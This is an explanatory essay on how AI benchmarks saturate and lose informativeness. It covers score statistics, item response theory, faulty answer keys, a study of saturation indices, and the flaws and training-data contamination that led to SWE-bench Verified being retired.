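# When AI benchmarks stop being informative, and what that says about AGI

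## What benchmarks measure, and three claims made from them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and forecasters and policymakers use those scores to judge AI progress. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, now master new tests quickly. The host of a podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds and runs benchmarks, says that most tests last months and very good ones last a year or two. After that, the top models all score near the maximum and researchers can no longer use the test to tell them apart, which they call saturation. Some people conclude only that the field needs a harder test. Others conclude that artificial general intelligence has arrived, or that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

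### How a test produces a score

FrontierMath, a set of original and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, is a convenient example because its makers publish the whole procedure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the rules for Tier 4, the hardest part. The model receives one problem and a standard prompt. It can reason at length and run Python code, and it must submit a short Python function that returns the answer. It has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and the software forces it to answer once it has used 660,000. The score is the share of problems answered correctly, with no credit for wrong or missing answers.

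A benchmark score can depend as much on the harness, the software that gives the model its prompt, tools and limits, as on the model itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The same model scores 62.7% with a minimal harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. Budgets and grading also affect scores. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, because models kept running out, and a correction in January 2026, after Epoch found one faulty grader and one faulty problem. A score therefore describes a model with a particular harness and budget, though people usually quote it as if it described the model alone.

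Luck also affects scores on hard tests, because these tests tend to be small. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score (roughly, how far chance would typically move it) is √(p(1 − p)/n). Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 19% of the 48 problems that Epoch AI scored in the first version of Tier 4. Its standard error is therefore √(0.19 × 0.81/48), or about 6 percentage points, which matches the margin Epoch AI lists. A rival that solved one more problem would have scored about 2 points higher, far too little to show that it was better.

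### From a score to an ability, and on to usefulness

A benchmark score measures a model's performance only on the tasks it has attempted. People care about the score because they use it to infer the model's ability, meaning its success on other tasks of the same kind, and then infer from that ability how useful the model will be in the world.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks it is safe to infer an ability from a benchmark score if the ability is close to what the benchmark tests and the model wasn't trained on the test. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham gives the example that a model that does well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, will also answer other self-contained science questions of that level. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski accepts this but asks what counts as similar, which is often unclear until someone runs the second test. When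 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Older vulnerabilities might have been in the training data, so OpenAI built another set from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The model scored 39% on that set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer tasks may just be harder, but either way the 100% did not show that the model could exploit known vulnerabilities in general.

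It also matters which ability is measured. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on indices that each combine many benchmarks. Astra scores a record 170 on the mathematics index, but its 164 on the software engineering index is below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

The step from ability to usefulness is longer. Adamczewski admits that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer half of the GPQA questions to affect the economy far more than it did. Burnham replies that people expected too much of benchmarks, and that the huge investment in AI and the growing revenue from it are real effects. Both can be right. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) suggests that test scores and economic effects differ because test tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check,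 whereas tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals shift along the way. Even a single model can score very differently on the two kinds of task. OpenAI reports 96.0% for Astra on GPQA Diamond, a version of the science test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same model at 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, in which human graders judge whether customers would have accepted a model's work on real jobs from a freelance platform.

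### Three score histories

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics. Guessing gives a score of 25%. When the exam came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 later reached 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and Lee notes that differences within that range could be noise. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

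Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, helped build a much harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in early 2025, they reported a best score of 8% on the full set of questions. Lee puts the best score at release at 13.4%, by OpenAI's o3-mini, and the record in April 2026 at 44.7%, by Google's Gemini 3.1. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic. That model used tools and the early 2025 models did not, so the rise from 8% reflects easier conditions as well as better models. The test still separates the leading models, with Astra, for example, at 57.2%.

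FrontierMath Tier 4 went through the same cycle much faster. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, each distilled from a research project lasting some weeks. Epoch published it in July 2025 and warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), gives the best score at launch as about 5%. Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) gives 6.3%, a difference of at most one of the 48 scored problems. That autumn GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, or six problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). By early 2026 the record was 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

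In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 43. Two of those are public, so 41 count towards the score. In September 2026 Astra solved 40 of the 41 (97.6%), including the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The early and late scores come from different versions of the test, which complicates this history. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the original set. It scored 19.5% on the revised set, according to the Epoch data reproduced in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Corrected problems and the larger token budget may explain the increase, but so may luck, since the model solved only six problems on the first set and eight on the second. Whatever the cause, the increase is small compared with the rise to 97.6%.

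The other is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 scored problems, with their solutions. If that access helped, OpenAI's models should do better on those 28. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had held back, though Epoch AI does not treat the difference as meaningful with so few problems. Anthropic had no such access, and its Claude Opus 5.5 has 95.0% in the same data from LLM Reference, so the rise looks real.

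### Three claims

People who see a history like this one make three different claims, and they often slide from one to another without notice.

**The narrow claim** is that test M no longer informs us about question Q for models in range R. A score is informative if it should change our beliefs about Q, which requires it to be more likely under one answer to Q than under another. Suppose M is Tier 4 and Q is which of two frontier models is better at such problems. Suppose also that in the long run one model would solve 96% of problems like these and the other 99%. If the problems are equally hard, the weaker model has about a 32% chance of scoring exactly 40 out of 41 and the stronger model about a 27% chance, so we learn almost nothing from a 40 about which model produced it. If Q is instead whether a model can solve more than half of such problems, the same score settles that question,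 because a model that solves exactly half would score 40 only about twice in a hundred billion attempts. The claim that a benchmark is "dead" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies Q and R.

**The general-intelligence claim** is that a particular system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to claiming this about Astra at its release. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize, whose test Astra had just nearly completed, does not claim that the model is an AGI.

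**The explosion claim** is that AI progress is now accelerating because AI does a growing share of AI research, a process called an intelligence explosion. One chart that gives many people the impression of acceleration shows models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take humans. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, lies above the chart's earlier trend.

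### Three uses of a score

The Q in the narrow claim usually comes from using a benchmark to rank models, track progress over time, or rule out a capability. Each use requires different things of a test.

Ranking requires only that models in the relevant range get different scores under the same conditions. Tier 4 no longer clearly separates the top models. By the autumn of 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had 100%, Astra 97.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 95.0%, with about one problem between each score and the next. Further down LLM Reference's list, the test still ranks models as well as it ever did, with GPT-6 Luna at 56.1%, Kimi K3 at 39.0% and Grok 4.7 at 17.1%, so it could help a company choose between cheaper models. A test can also fail to rank models that score far below its ceiling. GPT-5 Pro's record of 13% put it one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead that Epoch AI called statistically insignificant.

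To track progress, a benchmark also needs a scale that stays the same from year to year and leaves room for the next model. Tier 4 recorded a very large change between July 2025 and September 2026, and that record is still valid after saturation. But a model twice as good as Astra could add at most one solved problem. A benchmark can also fail to track progress while still ranking models correctly. If every model gets ten times the token budget from one month to the next, the new scores are comparable with each other but not with the old ones. When Epoch made that change, it reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models.

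Ruling a capability out means using a low score as evidence that a model cannot do something. Of the three claims, this one matters most when the capability would be dangerous, and it depends on the tester having tried hard enough to draw the capability out. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the researcher picked ten problems that GPT-5 had failed in all earlier runs and gave it 100 more attempts at each, bringing the total to 132 per problem. It solved none, which rules out a large reserve of problems that GPT-5 could solve with a hundred more tries. The result applies only to GPT-5, as later models' scores show.

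Testers who make little effort to draw out a model's ability can wrongly conclude that the model lacks it. ARC Prize reports that Astra, on its lowest reasoning setting above "none", scores 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with the minimal harness and 98.0% with the harness suited to the model.

A benchmark that cannot rank models can still be very good evidence of what they cannot do. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra resolved 3% of them, and the other four models resolved none. Those four cannot be ranked against each other, but their scores are good evidence that none of them could routinely settle leading open problems alone on that budget. The scores are weaker evidence that the models could not find the mathematical ideas, because they had to write every proof in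 Lean, a language that a computer can check, and a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it.

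## How a test runs out of room at the top

A test stops distinguishing between strong models long before any of them scores 100%. As scores rise, the models have less room to differ, and there are more questions that all of them answer correctly. Statisticians have formulas for both effects, and a few small calculations show how quickly a test becomes uninformative.

### The gap shrinks faster than the noise

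Suppose a test has 200 questions, and one model scores 94% and another 96%. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.7 and 1.4 points. For the difference between two models tested on independent samples of questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which comes to 2.2 points here. The gap of 2 points is smaller than its own standard error. By convention, researchers accept a difference at 95% confidence only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because two equal models would show a gap that large only one time in twenty. At these scores, a 2-point gap passes once the test has

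n = 1.96² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 0.02² ≈ 910 questions.

A test of 910 questions will still miss a true gap of 2 points about half the time, because the measured gap will come out smaller that often. To catch the difference four times out of five, we have to replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the number of questions to about 1,860. Miller works through a similar case with a 3-point gap and two models whose results are correlated, and gets 969 questions. He suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000, which is far more than the 41 in FrontierMath Tier 4.

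Comparisons get harder near the top because the gaps between models shrink faster than the standard errors. The term p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 100%, so high scores have smaller standard errors than middling ones. But if one model always makes half as many mistakes as another, the gap between them shrinks in proportion to the error rate, while the standard error shrinks only with its square root. When the two get 20% and 40% of the questions wrong, about 38 questions are enough to separate them at 95% confidence. At 2% and 4% it takes about 560 questions, and at 0.2% and 0.4% about 5,700.

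Both models usually answer the same questions, so an analyst can compare them question by question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so part of the luck cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single model's score. This halves the number of questions needed, from 910 to about 455. The 200-question test is still too short, even in the best case, where the 8 questions the stronger model misses are all among the 12 the weaker one misses. The models then disagree on only four questions, and the stronger model gets all four right. Two equally good models would split four disagreements that unevenly one time in eight.

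Testers can also ask each question several times and average the results. Wang distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time, and averaging reduces only the second kind. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model at 50% has to lead by 11 points to be clearly ahead in an unpaired comparison, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Near the ceiling, repeats help if the model occasionally fails any of the questions, because they measure how often it does. They add nothing if it always fails the same eight, in which case only new questions would help.

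Some tests are also less precise than their number of questions suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error tripled, so DROP is about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions.

The usual formula for the standard error fails when a model gets a perfect score. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 problems on Tier 4, so p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error, which would mean the model was certain to solve every such problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on simulated results with known true values. On 100-question tests, its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the older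 Wilson interval, which still gives sensible ranges at 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100% for Sol and from 87% to 99.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which missed one problem, so the two ranges largely overlap.

### Questions that are too easy carry no information

The calculations so far treat all questions alike. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, describes what happens to each question as models improve. It puts the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions on one scale. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version in which the probability of a correct answer is

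P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance.

A question's information measures how much one answer narrows down the estimate of a model's ability. It equals a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of answering correctly and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Information is highest when P is 50%. When P is close to 100%, we can predict the result, so we learn almost nothing from seeing it. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total.

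On a test of 100 equally difficult questions with a = 2, each question gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 unit of information about a model whose ability equals that difficulty. The total is 100, and the standard error is 0.1. For a model two units above the difficulty, P is 0.982, the total drops to about 7, and the standard error rises to 0.38. For a model three units above, P is 0.9975, the total is just under 1, and the standard error is 1.0.

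| Ability above difficulty | Expected score | Standard error of ability with 100 questions | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 100 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.15 | 240 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.38 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1.0 | 10,100 |

Researchers often set the scale so that one unit is the standard deviation of ability among the models they tested. On that scale, an error of 1.0 means the test can barely distinguish a good model from an outstanding one. The table also shows why raw scores are a poor guide to the pace of progress. A model gains 38 points when its ability improves from 0 to 1, but less than 2 points when it improves from 2 to 3. A plot of raw scores would therefore show progress slowing almost to a stop even though ability had grown steadily.

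Questions that separate models more sharply at one level of ability lose precision faster once models move past it. With a = 1 instead of 2, the same test is half as precise for models at the questions' difficulty, with a standard error of 0.2. But three units above that difficulty, its standard error is 0.47, less than half that of the sharper test.

Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so they become uninformative more gradually, but many of their questions do little to distinguish models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Before fitting their statistical model, they discarded 1,685 questions, or 8%, because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the correct one. The 114 models ranged from one with 0.8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards,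 to frontier models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that a large share of questions provided almost no information, especially about the weakest and strongest models. Part of this loss of information comes from treating each question's estimated difficulty as exact, and averaging over the plausible difficulties largely avoids it.

If only a few hard questions still distinguish models, a plain average can hide the differences. Hofmann and colleagues followed OLMo2-7B, a small open model, through the last 30% of its training, using 500 questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Its accuracy on randomly chosen questions stayed roughly flat, but when they matched the questions to the model's level, its estimated ability kept rising to the end. A flat score therefore does not prove that a test can no longer measure progress. This method has a limit that matters for frontier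 models. Questions that none of the models used for calibration could solve all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot finely measure the first model that solves them.

If a model answers every question correctly, a higher ability always explains the result better than a lower one, so the best estimate of its ability is infinite. Analysts avoid this with a prior, an assumption made before the test about which abilities are plausible. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the prior keeps the estimate finite even for such extreme results. But how far above the test the model appears to be then depends mostly on the prior, because the answers only set a lower bound.

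Some researchers doubt that item response theory suits language models. Wang cites two earlier studies in which it worked badly, and argues that when a model's answers vary a lot between attempts, no method can get a reliable signal from a few questions. Hofmann and colleagues agree that earlier such methods made scores fluctuate more during training, but attribute this to using the same questions for every model. In their own experiments, choosing 500 questions to suit the model roughly halved the fluctuations compared with random questions. The argument about the ceiling doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only that the success rate flatten out as it approaches its maximum.

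### Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

That maximum is often below 100%. If a share w of the answer keys are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer will score only 1 − w. MMLU's ceiling of about 93% is an example. Item response theory can represent it with two more parameters:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here c is roughly the chance of matching the answer key by guessing, and d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it. d is close to 1 for a sound question but low for one with a wrong key, because stronger models choose the marked answer less often.

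Land and Bikel used this to find wrong answer keys. They fitted each question's results twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the question if 0 fitted better. Of the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong keys. Among all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. GPT-5.4 made these judgments from the opinions of several strong models, so it could have repeated their mistakes, but some of the errors are obvious. In one question, the answer marked as correct is that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Land and Bikel also traced some errors to older benchmarks, whose questions the makers of newer ones had copied unchanged.

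Errors in the answer key lower a test's ceiling and also make models harder to compare. Suppose two models answer 97% and 99% of questions correctly. With independent samples and no errors in the key, about 375 questions are enough to tell them apart. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, the models score about 92% and 94%, and about 1,370 questions are needed. Comparing the models question by question removes most of this increase, because both miss the same faulty questions, but readers can't do this if a leaderboard shows only total scores.

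Whether such errors change how models rank probably depends on how close the models are to the ceiling. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, and 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, the best-known image recognition dataset. Correcting the errors in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, another image test, did not change the rankings. But Land and Bikel cite later work that found enough errors in MMLU to shift them.

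The hardest tests can have many faulty questions, because few people can check the answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that corrections to Humanity's Last Exam raised models' accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions that had been faulty. Tier 4 is a more extreme case, since Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of its 50 problems in June 2026. If all 19 had wrong answers before then, a perfect model would have scored 62%. If the best models had leveled off at that score, observers would naturally have concluded that the remaining problems were too hard for them.

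### Saturated or only stagnated

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) try to separate saturated benchmarks from stagnated ones. In both cases, the top models are statistically indistinguishable, but their scores are close to the ceiling on a saturated benchmark and well below it on a stagnated one. A saturated benchmark needs harder questions, while a stagnated one may become informative again when a new kind of model arrives. The conference slides by Akhtar and Reuel (2026), which have the same title, give the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example of stagnation that ended this way.

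The study covers 60 text-based benchmarks, which the researchers took mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. For each one they calculated an index from the scores of the top five models. First they estimated the standard error of the gap between the first and the fifth model. Then they divided the gap by this standard error to get a ratio R, and calculated the index as

S = exp(−R²).

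If all five models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between the first and fifth models grows relative to its standard error, S falls towards 0. A benchmark counts as highly saturated if S is at least 0.7, and very highly saturated at 0.9 or above. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The estimated standard error of that gap is 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and S is 0.92.

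By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those were very highly saturated. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Benchmarks with private test sets were not visibly less saturated, and neither were those that used free-form answers instead of multiple choice. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were somewhat less saturated than others of similar age.

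### How much the study can bear

The weakest part of the saturation score S is its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and almost never count as saturated. But this can change S greatly. If the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions, counting it as 100 questions gives the gap a standard error of 4 points and an S of about 0.78, which is highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points, the gap is almost five standard errors wide, and S is practically zero.

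Some reduction in the question count makes sense, because questions in large tests are often related. But for DROP, the grouping by passage reduced 9,622 questions to the equivalent of about 1,000, while taking the square root would reduce them to 98.

The researchers checked how much this choice matters. With the full test size, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label. So the study is decent evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence that about half of them are saturated.

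The cut-offs are also unusual. An S of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of 0.6 standard errors, while the ordinary test at 95% confidence treats any gap below 1.96 standard errors, or an S above about 0.02, as possible noise. Many benchmarks can fall between the two. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has an R of 1.23 and an S of 0.22, which the study labels low saturation, though the ordinary test would not distinguish the top models. The label is right, since the gap of 11.4 points is nearly nine standard errors wide when all 2,500 questions are counted, but the study reaches it only because its strict cut-off makes up for the reduced test size it uses.

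The formula for S also limits what the study can show about test size. It includes the number of questions, so a larger benchmark automatically gets a lower index than a smaller one with identical scores. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, but that effect is built into the formula, so the study doesn't test it.

There is some evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend alone was not statistically significant. Age consistently predicted saturation only in a regression that also included test size, popularity and other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for familiar tests, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. A simpler possible explanation is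 that people who wrote tests in 2019 chose questions that were hard for models at the time, and models have since moved several units up the ability scale.

The finding on private tests rests on only four of the 60 benchmarks. If half of all private benchmarks were saturated, a sample of four would measure that share with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so private tests could last far longer than public ones without the difference showing up in the study. Akhtar and Reuel nevertheless list private test sets among the myths about what prevents saturation. The data support only the weaker claim that keeping questions secret does not guarantee that a test will stay unsaturated for long, which Tier 4 also illustrates. Secrecy is mainly meant to stop questions from leaking into training data, and that leakage is a different problem from models crowding together at the top.

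Finally, the index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. The researchers rarely know a benchmark's true ceiling, so they use the highest score so far instead. The best model is then at the ceiling by definition, and only the crowding at the top affects S. On LiveBench, a regularly updated test, the top five models were within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%, and S was 0.99, the highest of the paper's five worked examples. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe this as stagnation. The top models on the 29 benchmarks are therefore hard to separate, but an unknown number of those benchmarks may still have room for higher scores.

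For LiveBench too, scores alone cannot show whether the models lack some ability that the remaining questions require or the questions themselves are faulty. Land and Bikel face the same ambiguity with single questions, since a low d can mean a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or one that is too hard for every model so far. The only way to find out is to examine the failures. Akhtar and colleagues mention that OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and found that many frequently failed tasks had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

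The scores also date from around the end of 2025. For example, the best GPQA Diamond score listed is 87.7%, but Astra has since reached 96.0%. The share of crowded benchmarks is probably higher now, at least among those that developers have not replaced.

### When a full score means mastery

A saturated benchmark is not necessarily a failure. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, top models' scores near the maximum may show that they have mastered the task. That is useful to know, and it is what AI developers are aiming for. The worst case, according to Akhtar and Reuel, is saturation on a test with known flaws, because people then wrongly believe it is settled that models have the ability.

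Someone has to check a model's last few mistakes to tell whether the model or the question is at fault. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did this for fifteen older benchmarks, most of which developers had stopped reporting. One was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The best models then scored about 95% on it, and most people assumed that faulty questions accounted for the missing 5%. The researchers gave each question to several frontier models, read every question that at least one model got wrong, and removed or corrected the bad ones. They removed 26 of the 300 GSM8K questions in their sample. On GSM8K and three other benchmarks, faulty questions outnumbered frontier models' mistakes.

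The common assumption was partly right, but real mistakes remained after the cleaning. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, no model available in January 2025 got everything right. Several models failed a question about someone who regrets stirring coffee with a pen because "it got full of ink". They had to say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, some models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Those models are old now, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. The method still has the same problem, because developers had retired these tests at scores of about 95% and so had little reason to look for the failures that the faulty questions concealed.

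Even a perfect score on a clean test only puts an upper limit on a model's error rate. If a model answers n questions without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below about 3/n. The cleaned GSM8K sample has 274 questions, so a perfect score on it rules out error rates above roughly 1.1%. That is accurate enough for a tutor who checks the answers, but a company processing a million such problems without review could still face about 11,000 mistakes. To show that the error rate is below one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 clean questions and no errors.

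## How scores come apart from the ability they stand for

A test can also fail while its scores keep rising and still distinguish between models. This happens when models gain points for reasons that have little to do with the ability the test is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of AI programming for about eighteen months, failed in this way for several reasons at once.

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of 2,294 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. Programmers had already resolved every issue, so each has a known fix. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change resolves the issue and whether it breaks anything else. Many of the original tasks were vague or unfairly graded, so OpenAI had software developers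 review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which it published in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company wanted the test partly for its safety framework, to judge how well models could act on their own.

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier. On 23 February OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to checks that rejected correct solutions and to models having seen some of the tasks in training. It concludes that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities".

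### Checks that reject good code and accept bad code

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the checks required details that were missing from the task description. For example, one set of checks imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that a model could only guess. In another 26, the checks tested for work beyond what the description asked for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its checks also cover two other problems that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

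Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the test. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the best models, at 80.9%, would have had almost no room left to improve. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the gain of the previous six months.

Other evidence suggests that unfair rejections are rarer. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review rejected code for 27 issues. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they found valid code for only one. With so few issues, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. This result conflicts with OpenAI's less than it seems to, because OpenAI examined only tasks that a model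 kept failing and asked whether the checks were unfair, while METR asked whether the rejected code was valid. Unfair checks often reject code that is wrong anyway. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the error rate for the whole test at 5–10% and labels the test "Flawed".

METR's main finding concerns the opposite error, in which a change passes the checks but the project's maintainers would turn it down. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 265 AI changes that had passed, written by five models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR rescaled the results to allow for their strictness. Even then, they would have turned down about half of the AI changes. Some of these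 had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of better work. But the experiment shows that a score of 60% doesn't mean a project could use the model's code for 60% of its issues. Maintainers also require more than correctness. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three other systems in which only 7.8% of the changes that passed were incorrect.

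### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test material or close copies of it. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because its code, issues and fixes are all public, and AI developers train models on the same projects. In one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning correctly suggested that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

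The most direct way to detect contamination is to test whether a model can reproduce benchmark material. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, while other models judged whether the answers contained details that GPT-5 had not revealed. All three reproduced a fix or the text of an issue for some tasks. Gemini reproduced one fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. These results prove that the models had seen those tasks, but they don't show how much that raised their scores.

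To estimate that, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the code. Their software reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what the program did. For example, a Django class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. These changes should hurt a model's performance more if it relies on memory than if it understands the code.

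| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's drop is not comparable with the others, because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, and rewording the issue caused almost none. The models also had to search much more. On one Django task, the model took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

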